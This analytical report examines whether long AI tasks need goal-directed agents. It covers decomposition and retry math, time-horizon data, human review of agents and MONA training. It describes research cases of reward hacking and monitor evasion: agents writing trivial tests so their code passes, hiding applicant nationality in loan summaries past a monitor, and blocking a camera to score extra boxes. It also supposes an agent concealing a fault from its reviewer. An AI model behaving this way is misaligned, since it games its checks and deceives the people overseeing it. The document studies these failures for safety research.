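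Nobody appears to have run such a comparison by the deadline, but the nearest evidence suggests that the first half of the prediction was wrong about whole novels and close to right about short passages. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had AI models and graduates of top writing programs imitate famous authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. When the models had only a prompt, readers with the same kind of training as the graduates strongly preferred the human writing, while general readers preferred the AI's. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, their statistical model gave the AI's excerpt a 58% chance of being preferred for quality by trained readers and a 70% chance by general readers. They kept the excerpts short partly because, in October 2025, they believed a language model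 could not yet sustain coherence, quality and plot over thousands of words by itself, though they expected that one eventually would. The models they tested, such as GPT-4o, were also no longer the best available.

The same study shows a problem with Turner's terms, because general readers agreed with each other about quality in only about 54% of comparisons, slightly more often than chance. With so little agreement, even a judge that always picked the more popular excerpt would match an individual reader at most about 64% of the time, below Turner's threshold of 70%. The result would also depend on who was reading. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) analysed judgments of 1,471 stories and found two kinds of reader. Non-experts mostly valued readable, rich prose, while experts mostly valued how a story developed its themes.

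Novels are harder still to judge because they take so long to read. Yang and Jin (2025), in *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, studied automatic judging with 600 newly published books and their readers' reviews. Scoring a book in parts and combining the scores, or scoring a summary of the book, worked better than revising a single judgment while reading through. However, a judge that reads only a summary will miss much of what makes a novel worth reading.

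AI has produced a great many books since then, and Turner may have been wrong by only a year or two. According to *StoryScope* (2026), a detection program flagged nearly 20% of a sample of 14,000 self-published novels on Amazon as largely AI-written. *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026) had people rate ten AI-generated books, one from each of ten models. The books scored above 4 out of 5 for coherence and fluency, but they averaged 49,000 words and the raters read only five passages from each. In *MultiGhostBench* (2026), a similar evaluation in several languages, the books scored 4.45 for coherence and 3.73 for how engaging they were. Neither study compared the books with ones from a bookstore. Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) reports research from Villanova University in which people were poor at telling AI-written fiction from human-written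 fiction, but dpa's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) makes clear that the research used short stories.

The second half of the prediction is harder to settle. It applied only if the first half came true, so by the deadline there was probably nothing to check. Turner also admitted not knowing how to define "tool-like" in a way that the other side would accept. And the systems that now write books often add a scaffold to the model. *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (2026) describes prompting models one chapter at a time, because many of them still handle long stories poorly. The system in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) keeps a record of the story's state as it writes. These systems fit Turner's expectation that the scaffold would supply most of an AI's agency, but they make it unclear whether to compare GPT-4 with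 the model or with the whole system.

A clear win for AI novels would also be weaker evidence about Soares's thesis than either side may have hoped. Soares did name a book series with foreshadowing as a typical long task, but a novelist faces few of the obstacles his argument relies on. A supplier's bankruptcy, for example, happens in a novel only if the author decides it should. Most of the difficulty comes from what the author has already written, and an agent that rereads its outline before each chapter can deal with much of that without being stubborn.

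## What task decomposition, checking and retries can achieve

Engineers handle almost any long job by splitting it into pieces, checking each piece before starting the next, and redoing any piece that fails. An agent that rereads its outline before each chapter is using a simple form of this method. If the method works well enough, a system can finish a long task even though no single model call does more than a few minutes' work. Soares's critics can then attribute the success to the method rather than to a goal inside the model.

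### A thousand steps at 99%

Suppose a job takes 1,000 steps, an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any wrong step ruins the result. The chance of getting everything right is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. An agent that checked its work only at the end, and started again whenever it found a mistake, would need about 23,000 attempts on average.

If we split the job into 100 blocks of 10 steps, the agent gets a whole block right 0.99^10 of the time, or about 90.4%. The chance of getting all 100 blocks right in a row is still 0.004%, so splitting alone doesn't help. But if each block is checked and redone when it is wrong, with up to three attempts, the agent fails a block only when all three attempts go wrong. That happens about 0.09% of the time, so the agent gets through all 100 blocks about 92% of the time. The repeated blocks add only about 10% to the work.

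That figure assumes a checker that catches every bad block. If the checker wrongly passes some of them, the chance of getting a block right within three attempts is

p(1 + c + c²), where c = (1 − p)(1 − m).

Here p is the chance that one attempt is right (0.904), m is the share of bad blocks that the checker passes, and c is the chance that an attempt is bad and the checker rejects it.

| Attempts allowed per block | Bad blocks the checker passes | Chance of finishing the job |
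|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.004% |
| 2 | none | 40% |
| 3 | none | 92% |
| 3 | 1% | 83% |
| 3 | 5% | 55% |
| no limit | 5% | 59% |

Retries fix only the mistakes that the checker catches. If the checker misses 5% of mistakes, allowing unlimited attempts is barely better than allowing three, while a better checker improves the odds of success a lot.

The calculation also assumes that the agent can undo a bad block. A mistake it can't undo, such as sending the wrong invoice to every customer, lowers the chance of finishing exactly as much as one the checker misses. If the checker catches every bad block but 5% of them can't be undone, the chance of finishing is again 55%.

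The least realistic assumption is that attempts fail independently. Suppose an agent gets three attempts at each of a set of tasks near its 50% horizon, and a perfect checker identifies any success. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, the agent would finish 87.5% of the tasks. If instead it always fails a third of the tasks, always completes another third and has a 50% chance per attempt on the rest, roughly the pattern METR found with GPT-5, it would finish 62.5%, and more attempts could not raise that above two thirds.

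### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

The same multiplication might explain why agents do worse on longer tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of a task, counted in the time a person would need. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive isotope:

S(t) = 0.5^(t/h),

where t is the length of the task and h is the 50% time horizon. Doubling the length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, of the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of it and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

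Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, took the model's good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. Soares uses "wanting" mostly to mean recovering from setbacks, so if Ord is right, the agents of early 2025 showed little wanting.

The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough to 0.32, given the noise. Newer data fit worse. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about an hour and ten minutes, a ratio of 0.10. Errors in the estimated human times explain part of the gap, because they tend to lower the 80% horizon and, for the strongest models, raise the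 50% horizon. After a rough correction for these errors, the ratio is between 0.17 and 0.20, depending on the curve used.

Some of the remaining gap may also come from METR's standard curve. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and these failures flatten the whole curve. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 80% horizon nearly doubled, but its 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9 despite the better record.

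Hamilton (2026) tried a more flexible model from the study of survival times, the Weibull distribution:

S(t) = e^(−(λt)^k).

λ sets how quickly the agent fails overall, and k sets how the failure rate changes as the task goes on. A k of 1 gives Ord's constant rate, and a k below 1 means that the rate falls. Every model came out below 1, with recent ones between 0.6 and 0.9, and people came out at about 0.37. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate on the strength of this analysis. A k of 0.6 implies a ratio of 0.15, which is close to the corrected figures for Opus 4.6.

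Hamilton read the falling failure rate as a sign that agents succeed by overcoming problems as they go. That would support Soares's argument, but the data don't establish it. They show whether agents finished tasks of different lengths, not when failures happened within a run. Ord had already pointed out that if some tasks are easier per minute than others, each with its own constant failure rate, the average rate across all of them will appear to fall. METR's finding that agents always fail some tasks and always pass others of similar length makes this explanation plausible.

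The distinction matters when a job is split up. Suppose the failure rate does fall during single runs, with k at 0.6, and an agent with a 12-hour horizon faces a 12-hour job. It has a 50% chance of success if it works straight through. If 12 fresh agents each do an hour of the work, the chance drops to 15%, because each agent starts in the early period, when failure is most likely. Checking each hour's work perfectly and allowing up to three independent attempts at it raises the chance to 96%.

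So decomposition depends on how reliable agents are at short pieces of work, which is where the data are weakest. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, the constant-rate model gives a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, while a Weibull curve with a k of 0.6 gives under 40 seconds. METR's curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull. Hamilton estimates that telling these two curves apart at very high success rates could take more than 10,000 tasks, far more than METR's suite contained.

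### A million moves without a mistake

The most extreme test of the method used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. The player moves one disk at a time and can't put a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, and 20 disks take 1,048,575. In 2025, leading reasoning models solved the puzzle reliably only up to five or six disks, which takes at most 63 moves.

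In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a language model solve the 20-disk version perfectly. Their system makes each move as follows.

1. It gives a fresh model call the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and asks for the next move and the position that results.
2. It discards any answer that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes), because confused reasoning tends to show up in these ways.
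3. It keeps asking until one answer is three votes ahead of every other, then makes that move and starts again from the new position.

If each answer is right with probability p and the wrong answers all agree with each other, which is the worst case, the right one wins a race to a lead of k votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

The model's error rate was on the order of one in a thousand, so taking a single answer per move would give essentially no chance of finishing. Requiring the chosen answer to lead by two votes raises the chance to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the computation needed for a job with s steps grows roughly as s × ln s.

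Even so, the run took more than three million model calls. To limit the cost, Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. They estimated that this would save thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered. A reasoning model would have cost more even if it never made a mistake. The cost also rises exponentially with the number of moves given to each call, because longer answers rarely match exactly enough to count as votes for the same answer.

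No call in this system needed a goal beyond the next move, and the tower still ended up on the right peg. So a very long sequence of dependent steps doesn't require a model that persists. But the puzzle contains no surprises. The strategy in the prompt covers every position, much as Chapman's short set of rules covered every arrangement of blocks, and a few lines of ordinary code would solve it. Meyerson and colleagues deliberately gave the model the strategy to test whether it could follow instructions, and they acknowledge that working out how to split up a task is a separate, open problem. Their result is a better answer to the objection that models can't keep going through long tasks than to Soares's argument about obstacles.

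Voting also needs the right answer to be the most common one at every step. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried the same approach on Checkers Jumping, in which two groups of n pieces swap places along a strip by sliding and jumping. The puzzle takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, so 13 pieces a side need only 195. Again the prompt contained the full strategy. The model o4-mini almost never erred on most moves, but on a few it gave the same wrong answer more than half the time. On those moves, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. Solving each step in isolation stopped working beyond 11 pieces a side, even though the puzzle took thousands of times fewer moves than the 20-disk one.

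Their remedy is to have each call look slightly further ahead. When the votes disagree, the system has the model play out the next eight moves, both from the current position and from the one before, and counts what these sequences imply for the disputed move. A bad move often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, so the model may detect and correct it. With this change, o4-mini solved the 13-piece puzzle in 76% of runs. Looking ahead therefore helped on hard steps, and a system built from completely isolated steps cannot look ahead.

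### Errors that breed errors

One reason for starting each step afresh is that a model's past mistakes can cause new ones. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied this with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first total right. But when the models had to answer without reasoning first, even the best in the first group tested, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes after 15 turns.

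If every step had the same accuracy p and no errors were corrected, a model would complete tasks of ln(s) / ln(p) steps with success rate s. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% would lengthen the tasks it completes half the time from 69 steps to 693. Small gains in accuracy can therefore have large effects on long tasks, which is why Sinha and colleagues think tests made of short questions understate progress.

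In practice, accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the model made. Larger models handled long, error-free records better, but they too made more errors when the record contained earlier ones.

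Models that had learned through reinforcement learning to reason before answering were largely unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may have made these models less oriented toward continuing a text in the same vein and more oriented toward succeeding at the task. Soares would expect that change to come with better performance on long tasks. Alternatively, the models may work out each turn afresh because their earlier reasoning is no longer in their context. Another of their tests gives some support to the second explanation. An ordinary model lasted longer when all but the most recent turns were deleted from its context, with no change to the model itself.

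Reasoning also let models complete more steps in a single answer. In a test of adding up the numbers assigned to a list of words, with at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Adding numbers is much simpler than agent work, but agents also repeat or build on their own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues estimated that this happened in between 20% and 48% of the failures in published records of agent runs, depending on the benchmark.

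### What the scaffolds of 2026 do

Real jobs rarely come with a complete strategy, so recent scaffolds divide the work into subtasks as they go. LongHorizon-Harness has a manager, an executor and an auditor, and keeps a written record of the task outside all three. The record lists what the user requires, what the system has produced and what it has learned, and labels each entry completed, pending, blocked or untrusted.

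1. The manager compares the record with the original request and writes instructions for one subtask, including how to tell when it is finished. It has no access to the computer.
2. The executor carries out the subtask without seeing what happened in earlier rounds, apart from the record and any relevant audit reports. Its own claim to have finished changes nothing in the record.
3. The auditor inspects the files, screens and logs, which it may not alter, and reports what the executor really completed.
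4. The manager updates the record from the audit and chooses the next subtask. It stops if the work is done, if nothing more can advance it, if it needs something from the user, or after 25 rounds.

Ma and colleagues illustrate the effect with a job involving a network-analysis program in which a dialog box stopped responding. In an ordinary loop, the model Qwen 3.7-Plus detected the problem but kept returning to the same box for more than 400 steps. With the new scaffold, the same model listed the evidence it still lacked and collected that instead, and its score rose from 0.59 to 0.92. The first run showed persistence but little flexibility, which the written list supplied in the second. A tester who saw only the two runs would have judged the second system much more goal-directed, though the model was the same.

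The scaffold's gains vary widely. Besides the large improvement already mentioned, Qwen 3.7-Plus went from 69.7% to 77.2% on a set of command-line tasks, and from 2.8% to 8.3% on desktop tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. On 34 of the desktop tasks, the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 went from about a fifth to about a third. The gains were largest on work that involved many connected changes to files or programs, and performance fell on some short analytical tasks. Even when an audit reveals that an answer is wrong, it can't give the model a skill it lacks.

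The auditor, which did the checking, used between 19% and 38% of all tokens, while the manager used no more than about 8%. The scaffold more than doubled total token use on one benchmark but cut it by 24% on the command-line tasks, presumably by saving the agent from long dead ends.

*OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of decomposition and checking separately. The researchers ran GLM-5.2 on 104 everyday jobs, such as researching a topic and turning the findings into a report, and had another model score the results. Without either technique, the agent scored 77.1 out of 100. Adding only decomposition or only a final check raised the score to about 80.4. Adding both raised it to 82.1, but the average time rose from 28 minutes to 54. Most of the score therefore came from a capable model in a fairly simple loop. Even the plainest version had tools and a memory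 that compressed its notes, and the researchers kept the memory because jobs failed without it.

These results don't show in general where ability at long tasks comes from, which Chen and colleagues list among the field's most important unsolved measurement problems. A weak model in an elaborate scaffold can beat a stronger one in a simple loop, as Qwen did on 17 game-related tasks, but that is little evidence about whether the model or the scaffold will matter more as models improve.

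### Proofs and a nearly perfect checker

The method works best in mathematics written in a computer language such as Lean, where a program can check every step of a proof. For example, a team could ask agents to translate a long published proof into Lean.

The team would set the target by choosing the theorem. The mathematicians who wrote the original proof would have done much of the splitting, because a published proof already divides the work into smaller results that agents can tackle one at a time. The program would do the checking. In the terms used for the thousand-step job, m is close to zero, a failed attempt uses up only computing time, and anything the agents write can be undone. The program can't check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intend by the theorem, so somebody has to read that part, but it is a tiny fraction of the whole.

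Even this job might involve more than copying. If the published proof contained an error that nobody had planned for, some part of the system would have to find another way to prove the same theorem. The checker couldn't do this, because it can only reject bad repairs.

### Whether a retry loop wants its check to pass

Suppose a scaffold asks a model for March's sales total, checks that every date in the sales file falls in March, and asks again whenever the check fails. If someone substitutes February's file, the scaffold rejects the result and retries until a file passes. The whole system returns to the same outcome after a disturbance, so by Soares's definition it wants that outcome, even if each model call inside it has no memory of the others and no preference about the outcome.

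Critics who offer retries as an alternative to wanting have therefore only moved the wanting, which is now in the request, the check and the rule for trying again. But anyone can read a ten-line check, change the month to April, or set the number of attempts to three. The loop also ends when the check passes, so nothing remains that might pursue sales totals the next day. Someone worried about standing goals has good reason to prefer this kind of wanting to the kind that training has put somewhere in a model's weights.

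However, the loop selects for passing the check, which may differ from doing the job. The difference grows as the work gets harder. If 90% of attempts are right and the checker passes 5% of the bad ones, more than 99% of the accepted work is good. If only 1% of attempts are right, the same checker accepts about five bad pieces for every good one. Unlimited retries make this worse, because the loop will eventually produce something that passes. Belrose and Pope's imaginary hospital planner failed in the same way when it searched through too many plans.

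How much of the steering the loop does depends on how often a single attempt succeeds. If nine attempts in ten succeed, the model does nearly all the steering and the loop catches the occasional failure, but if one in a thousand succeeds, the loop does most of the steering by discarding failures until an attempt happens to succeed, much as natural selection does. Soares allows for this second case when he grants that enough fast trial and error might cure cancer. Making thousands of attempts is practical for a proof or a piece of code, where each may cost a few cents. When an attempt is a year-long clinical trial with patients, the next one has to be better than random, so something has to understand why the last one failed. LongHorizon-Harness already works this way, since its manager reads the audit before deciding what to try next.

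### Work that nobody can check or split in advance

Checking and retries help only if the checker has information the worker lacks. A model reviewing its own answer often has no such information. When Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their running totals at every turn, some did better at first but ran out of room for the extra text, and others made arithmetic mistakes while verifying. Chen and colleagues found more generally that self-correction doesn't reliably improve a model's reasoning without outside evidence. A failed test or a missing file provides such evidence. Essays, strategies and research plans provide much less, so checking them usually depends on a person's judgment.

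A second checker helps only if it makes different mistakes. In the thousand-step job, a checker that misses 5% of bad blocks gives a 55% chance of finishing. Adding another that independently misses 5% raises the chance to 89%. If the second checker is the same model with a different prompt and misses the same bad blocks, the chance stays at 55%. LongHorizon-Harness normally uses one model in all three roles, so its auditor may misunderstand the user's request in the same way as the executor. The auditor helps mainly by looking at the actual files. Pushkin and Abbé found that different models struggled with largely different moves in the same puzzle, which suggests using a different model to check. That will help less with errors that all the models learned from similar text.

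Decomposition is hardest when nobody can name the pieces of a job in advance, as is often the case when debugging a complex system. Meyerson and colleagues could divide their job into a million parts because the puzzle's rules define a move. In LongHorizon-Harness, the manager has to repeatedly compare what has happened with what the user wanted and decide what to do next, while keeping to the original request. Soares says a successful system must do this. The manager's target is a prompted goal that anyone can read in the request, and the executor needs much less information about it. But some part of the system has to choose the next piece based on what would serve the whole job, and in most scaffolds that part is a language model.

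## How human checkpoints and step-by-step approval change the agent's aim

When nobody can specify the parts of a job in advance, a person can choose them as the work goes on. At a human checkpoint, someone reviews the work and decides whether and how it continues. People can also judge a model's steps earlier, during training, by rewarding the ones that look good to them. A company can use either method without the other. A checkpoint only changes what a finished model does next, while rewards during training change the model itself and so may change what it aims at.

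### A six-month project reviewed every hour

In a hypothetical project, an agent has to move a hospital's appointment system to new software. The work would take a skilled person six months, or 1,040 hours at 40 hours a week, and a reviewer checks the result after each portion that would take that person an hour.

In the first week, the reviewer asks for a list of the clinics that use the old system. The agent finds that the official list is three years out of date, so it builds one from recent appointments. For the hour this takes, the agent has to aim for an accurate list and keep to that aim when the obvious source fails. It doesn't need to care whether the hospital switches to the new software. The reviewer notices that one clinic is missing because it takes bookings on paper, and makes that clinic the next task.

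In week 9, the agent spends an hour making a search page faster, and does it well. The reviewer knows the hospital is about to drop the page, so she gives the agent something else to do. In week 20, the agent fixes a fault that deletes the second of two appointments on the same day. The reviewer remembers the billing department uses the same records and asks for a check there first. The agent works toward a goal within each hour, while the reviewer compares the project with what the hospital will need at the end.

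Step-by-step approval changes the agent's aim only if the reviewer chooses the pieces of the task. A reviewer who types "continue" 1,040 times lets the agent choose them and adds only a chance to stop the work.

The interval between reviews determines how long the agent must direct its own work. The table below applies METR's curve to the best public models of May 2026, which have a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours.

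| Work between reviews | Reviews in six months | Chance that a piece is right first time |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 1,040 | 84% |
| One day | 130 | 57% |
| One week | 26 | 31% |

Newer models would do better on tasks of every length, though hospital work is probably messier than METR's tasks. With hourly reviews, an agent that would usually fail at a week's work can still contribute to a six-month project. But about 170 hours of the agent's work will need redoing, and the reviewer has to notice which ones. At ten minutes each, the reviews take 173 hours, or more than four working weeks.

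### How closely people watch agents

The best data on how people actually supervise agents come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyzed millions of interactions from two sources. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent. In the interface customers use to build their own agents, it could see only individual tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command. Claude classified the records because privacy rules prevented staff from reading them.

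In Claude Code, a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes by January 2026. Turns of an hour were still very rare, but an agent can do several hours' worth of human work in 45 minutes.

People changed how they supervised the agent as they got used to it. New users let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also have been giving the agent harder work, which needs more correction.

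People supervised individual actions less on complex tasks. Among customers' own agents, a person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. These figures are upper limits because Claude sometimes mistakenly identified human involvement.

When Claude Code stopped by itself, it was most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). When users interrupted it, they were most often correcting it or supplying technical context it lacked (32%). Only 5% of interruptions were to change the requirements. So people mostly supplied choices and knowledge, much like the hospital reviewer, and rarely had to remind the agent what the job was.

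People seem to use much less judgment when approving single actions than when reviewing plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of requests for permission to act but reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them. Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

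The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user, and Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces these requests with an automatic checker. Even so, the fall during sessions is a bad sign for anyone planning 1,040 reviews. A reviewer who caught faulty hours at the testers' rate would let through more than 140 of the 170. But reading an hour's finished work differs from glancing at a command, and the rejection rate for plans suggests that people think harder when they have something substantial to judge.

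### Rewarding the steps that look good

Reviews don't change what the agent was trained to aim at. In the discussion of Soares's post, Greenblatt proposes using human ratings during training. A developer who wants an AI to achieve something over six months could have a person rate each hour of its work by how much it seems to advance that objective. Greenblatt thinks an AI trained this way is much less likely to want the distant result, and more likely to want to do whatever makes the rater expect good results or something else that goes along with high ratings.

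Process-based training rewards each step by how good it looks to an overseer, while outcome-based training rewards the final result. Stuhlmüller and Byun, of the research non-profit Ought, made an early case for process-based training in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, and credited the main ideas to Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato. At the time, they thought it was unclear which kind would produce the most powerful systems, and that it was crucial to push for process-based training before the field settled on outcome-based training.

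A step can be large and unreadable. Steven Byrnes describes a version in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (2023) in which the AI may think privately for hours, as long as it can't affect the outside world during that time. It then proposes an action, such as sending an email. A person examines a sample of these proposals before anyone carries them out, and the reward for each one examined adjusts only the thinking that led to it.

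The last condition matters because, if training rewarded the total of all the hourly ratings, the hospital agent could gain by leaving a small fault in one hour and earning a high rating for repairing it in the next. To remove this incentive, training has to reward each hour as if no others followed.

### How MONA divides the work

Farquhar and others at Google DeepMind turned this into a precise method called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Their paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), *MONA*, sets its objective beside that of ordinary reinforcement learning. In slightly simplified notation, ordinary training looks for the action a₁ that maximizes

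r(s₁, a₁) + E[ γ·r(s₂, a₂) + γ²·r(s₃, a₃) + … ],

while MONA looks for the action that maximizes

rᴵ(s₁, a₁) + rᴬ(s₁, a₁).

- s is the situation at each step, a is the action taken there, and r is the reward for it.
- E averages over what might happen next, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.
- rᴵ is the immediate reward for the step.
- rᴬ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action will help later, made without seeing what it leads to.

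In ordinary training, a model learns foresight from later rewards. It learns to do whatever tends to be followed by high rewards, even if nobody understands why that works. The only foresight that training rewards in MONA comes from the overseer.

In one of the MONA paper's test cases, an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program, which has to pass them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that easy and thorough tests each earn 0.9 because both are correct, and that the program then earns 1.0 on the easy tests but only 0.6 on the thorough ones. Ordinary training rewards the total, which is 1.9 with easy tests and 1.5 with thorough ones, so the agent learns to set itself easy tests. MONA rewards the test-writing step by itself, and since both kinds of test earn 0.9, the agent has no reason to prefer easy ones. If the overseer adds 0.2 for thoroughness, the agent learns to write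 thorough tests under MONA, but under ordinary training easy tests still earn more, 1.9 to 1.7.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this. Ordinary training gives an agent an incentive to control every later situation and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current situation, the immediate reward and the approval. It may still try to make its action look better than it is, which they call single-step reward hacking, but it has no incentive to prepare a trick now that would bring reward several steps later.

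### What the experiments found

The researchers compared the two methods in three settings and gave both the same rewards. The only difference was whether later rewards could influence earlier steps.

In the programming case, the researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model. It was already good at such problems, so they told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. Under ordinary training, it learned to write trivial tests and programs that passed them. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers held back. The MONA agent earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

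In the second setting, the same model summarized a loan application and then decided whether to accept it using only the summary. A monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 as having a very low ratio of debt to income, and an otherwise identical English teacher as having very little disposable income. The agent scored almost perfectly, and the monitor rarely penalized it. The MONA agent scored about 70%, and changing the nationality made no difference to its decisions.

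The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so an agent that first blocks the camera can score with two boxes. The agent learned this trick under ordinary training but not under MONA. When the researchers trained it on rewards from several steps ahead, it was more likely to learn the trick. But when they made the overseer's approval less accurate, the agent needed training on rewards from further ahead to complete the task at all. So a developer whose overseer is inaccurate may have to accept some of the risk that MONA is meant to remove.

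The approval must not depend on an action's actual outcome. In another experiment with the loans, the researchers approved each summary according to the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The agent soon learned again to hide the nationality in its summaries. This rules out the easiest way to automate the overseer, which is to try each action and check the result.

A later study, Heath's *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), confirmed the original contrast in DeepMind's released data. The ordinary agent used the camera trick in 91.5% of games and the MONA agent in none. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with programs trained on examples to predict good and bad behavior. With the best of these, the agent did not cheat, but it did what it was supposed to in only 11.9% of games, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer.

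These agents had at most 3,072 training steps, while the original ones had about a million, and Heath attributes their failures to too little training. The absence of cheating is therefore weak evidence too, because an agent that can hardly push one box into the hole is unlikely to discover how to score with two. We also can't infer much from the original results about a project with a thousand steps, because both of the settings with language models had only two.

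### Whether an overseer can approve a discovery

Farquhar and colleagues, who designed MONA, accept that it may reduce performance. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat a champion with the help of Move 37, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that an agent trained with MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn, since nobody would have approved it in advance. They see the method as preparation for much more capable systems, whose mistakes people might be unable to detect, and don't recommend it for today's.

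Byrnes thinks an AI trained this way could be so limited that it would achieve nothing of significance. Even a lazy employee expects to see the boss again next week and to deal with the replies to today's emails. The AI works on each email without regard for anything that happens after the boss judges it. It makes no effort of its own to move the project forward, so progress depends entirely on the boss's judgments.

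In one of his examples, an AI designing an airplane proposes asking the bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. This may be the right question, but to reward it properly, an auditor must be able to tell it from thousands of similar questions that wouldn't help the project. That takes knowledge the AI has built up over the whole project, and an auditor who needs the same knowledge may end up redoing much of the work. The hospital reviewer is in a better position because they have followed the project from its first hour.

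Steps taken to learn something are even harder to judge. Suppose the AI asks to buy a $225 document on laser safety because it is unsure of a rule. The auditor can judge whether a person would be unsure, but not whether the AI is. Training will then favor questions that sound sensible over those that would resolve the AI's own confusion. Byrnes considers resolving confusion central to doing anything difficult.

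In the discussion of a companion post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, also called *MONA*, a participant raised a similar worry that agents that use computers would learn actions that look good to the judge but accomplish nothing. Rohin Shah replied with the example of booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on the menu, but would then approve going back and clicking the booking link. The agent would be somewhat inefficient but not useless. Shah also suggested letting the overseer see the immediate result of each click.

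Shah's reply works for restaurant bookings because the overseer understands them fully. In unfamiliar work, the overseer might keep approving the wrong click. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that developers could pay for much better judgment during training, for example by commissioning a research team or running a prediction market on whether an action will help. But in the loan problem, traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward, and raise the approval without anyone asking whether the trick was acceptable.

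If the overseer can't make a discovery, it has to come from the AI's thinking within a step. Byrnes points out that training would then reward the AI for setting itself subgoals, planning ahead and inventing strategies during its hours of private thought, because these lead to better proposals. If developers allow it only a little thinking per step, he stops worrying about dangerous plans but doubts that it can do much useful work. So for hard problems, an AI that needs approval for each step still reasons about outcomes, but training rewards that reasoning only when it leads to proposals that people can recognize as good.

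Byrnes limits his argument to a future kind of AI that learns somewhat like a human brain, and says it might not apply to language models. He also says step-by-step approval might not make the AI that existed when he wrote any less capable, and might even make it more capable.

### What an approval-seeking model wants

By Soares's definition, a model wants approval if it keeps finding ways to win the next approval despite obstacles. Greenblatt's proposal therefore still produces an agent that wants something, but that want should concern only what happens by the end of the hour.

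Wanting approval at the next review is a standing goal because it carries over to new assignments, like an employee's wish to please the boss, but it extends only as far as that review. Suppose the hospital agent discovers a fault in the appointment system five minutes before a review. An agent that wanted the system to work would report the fault. One that wanted only this hour's approval might keep quiet if the reviewer was unlikely to notice, but it would have no reason to arrange an easier reviewer for next month.

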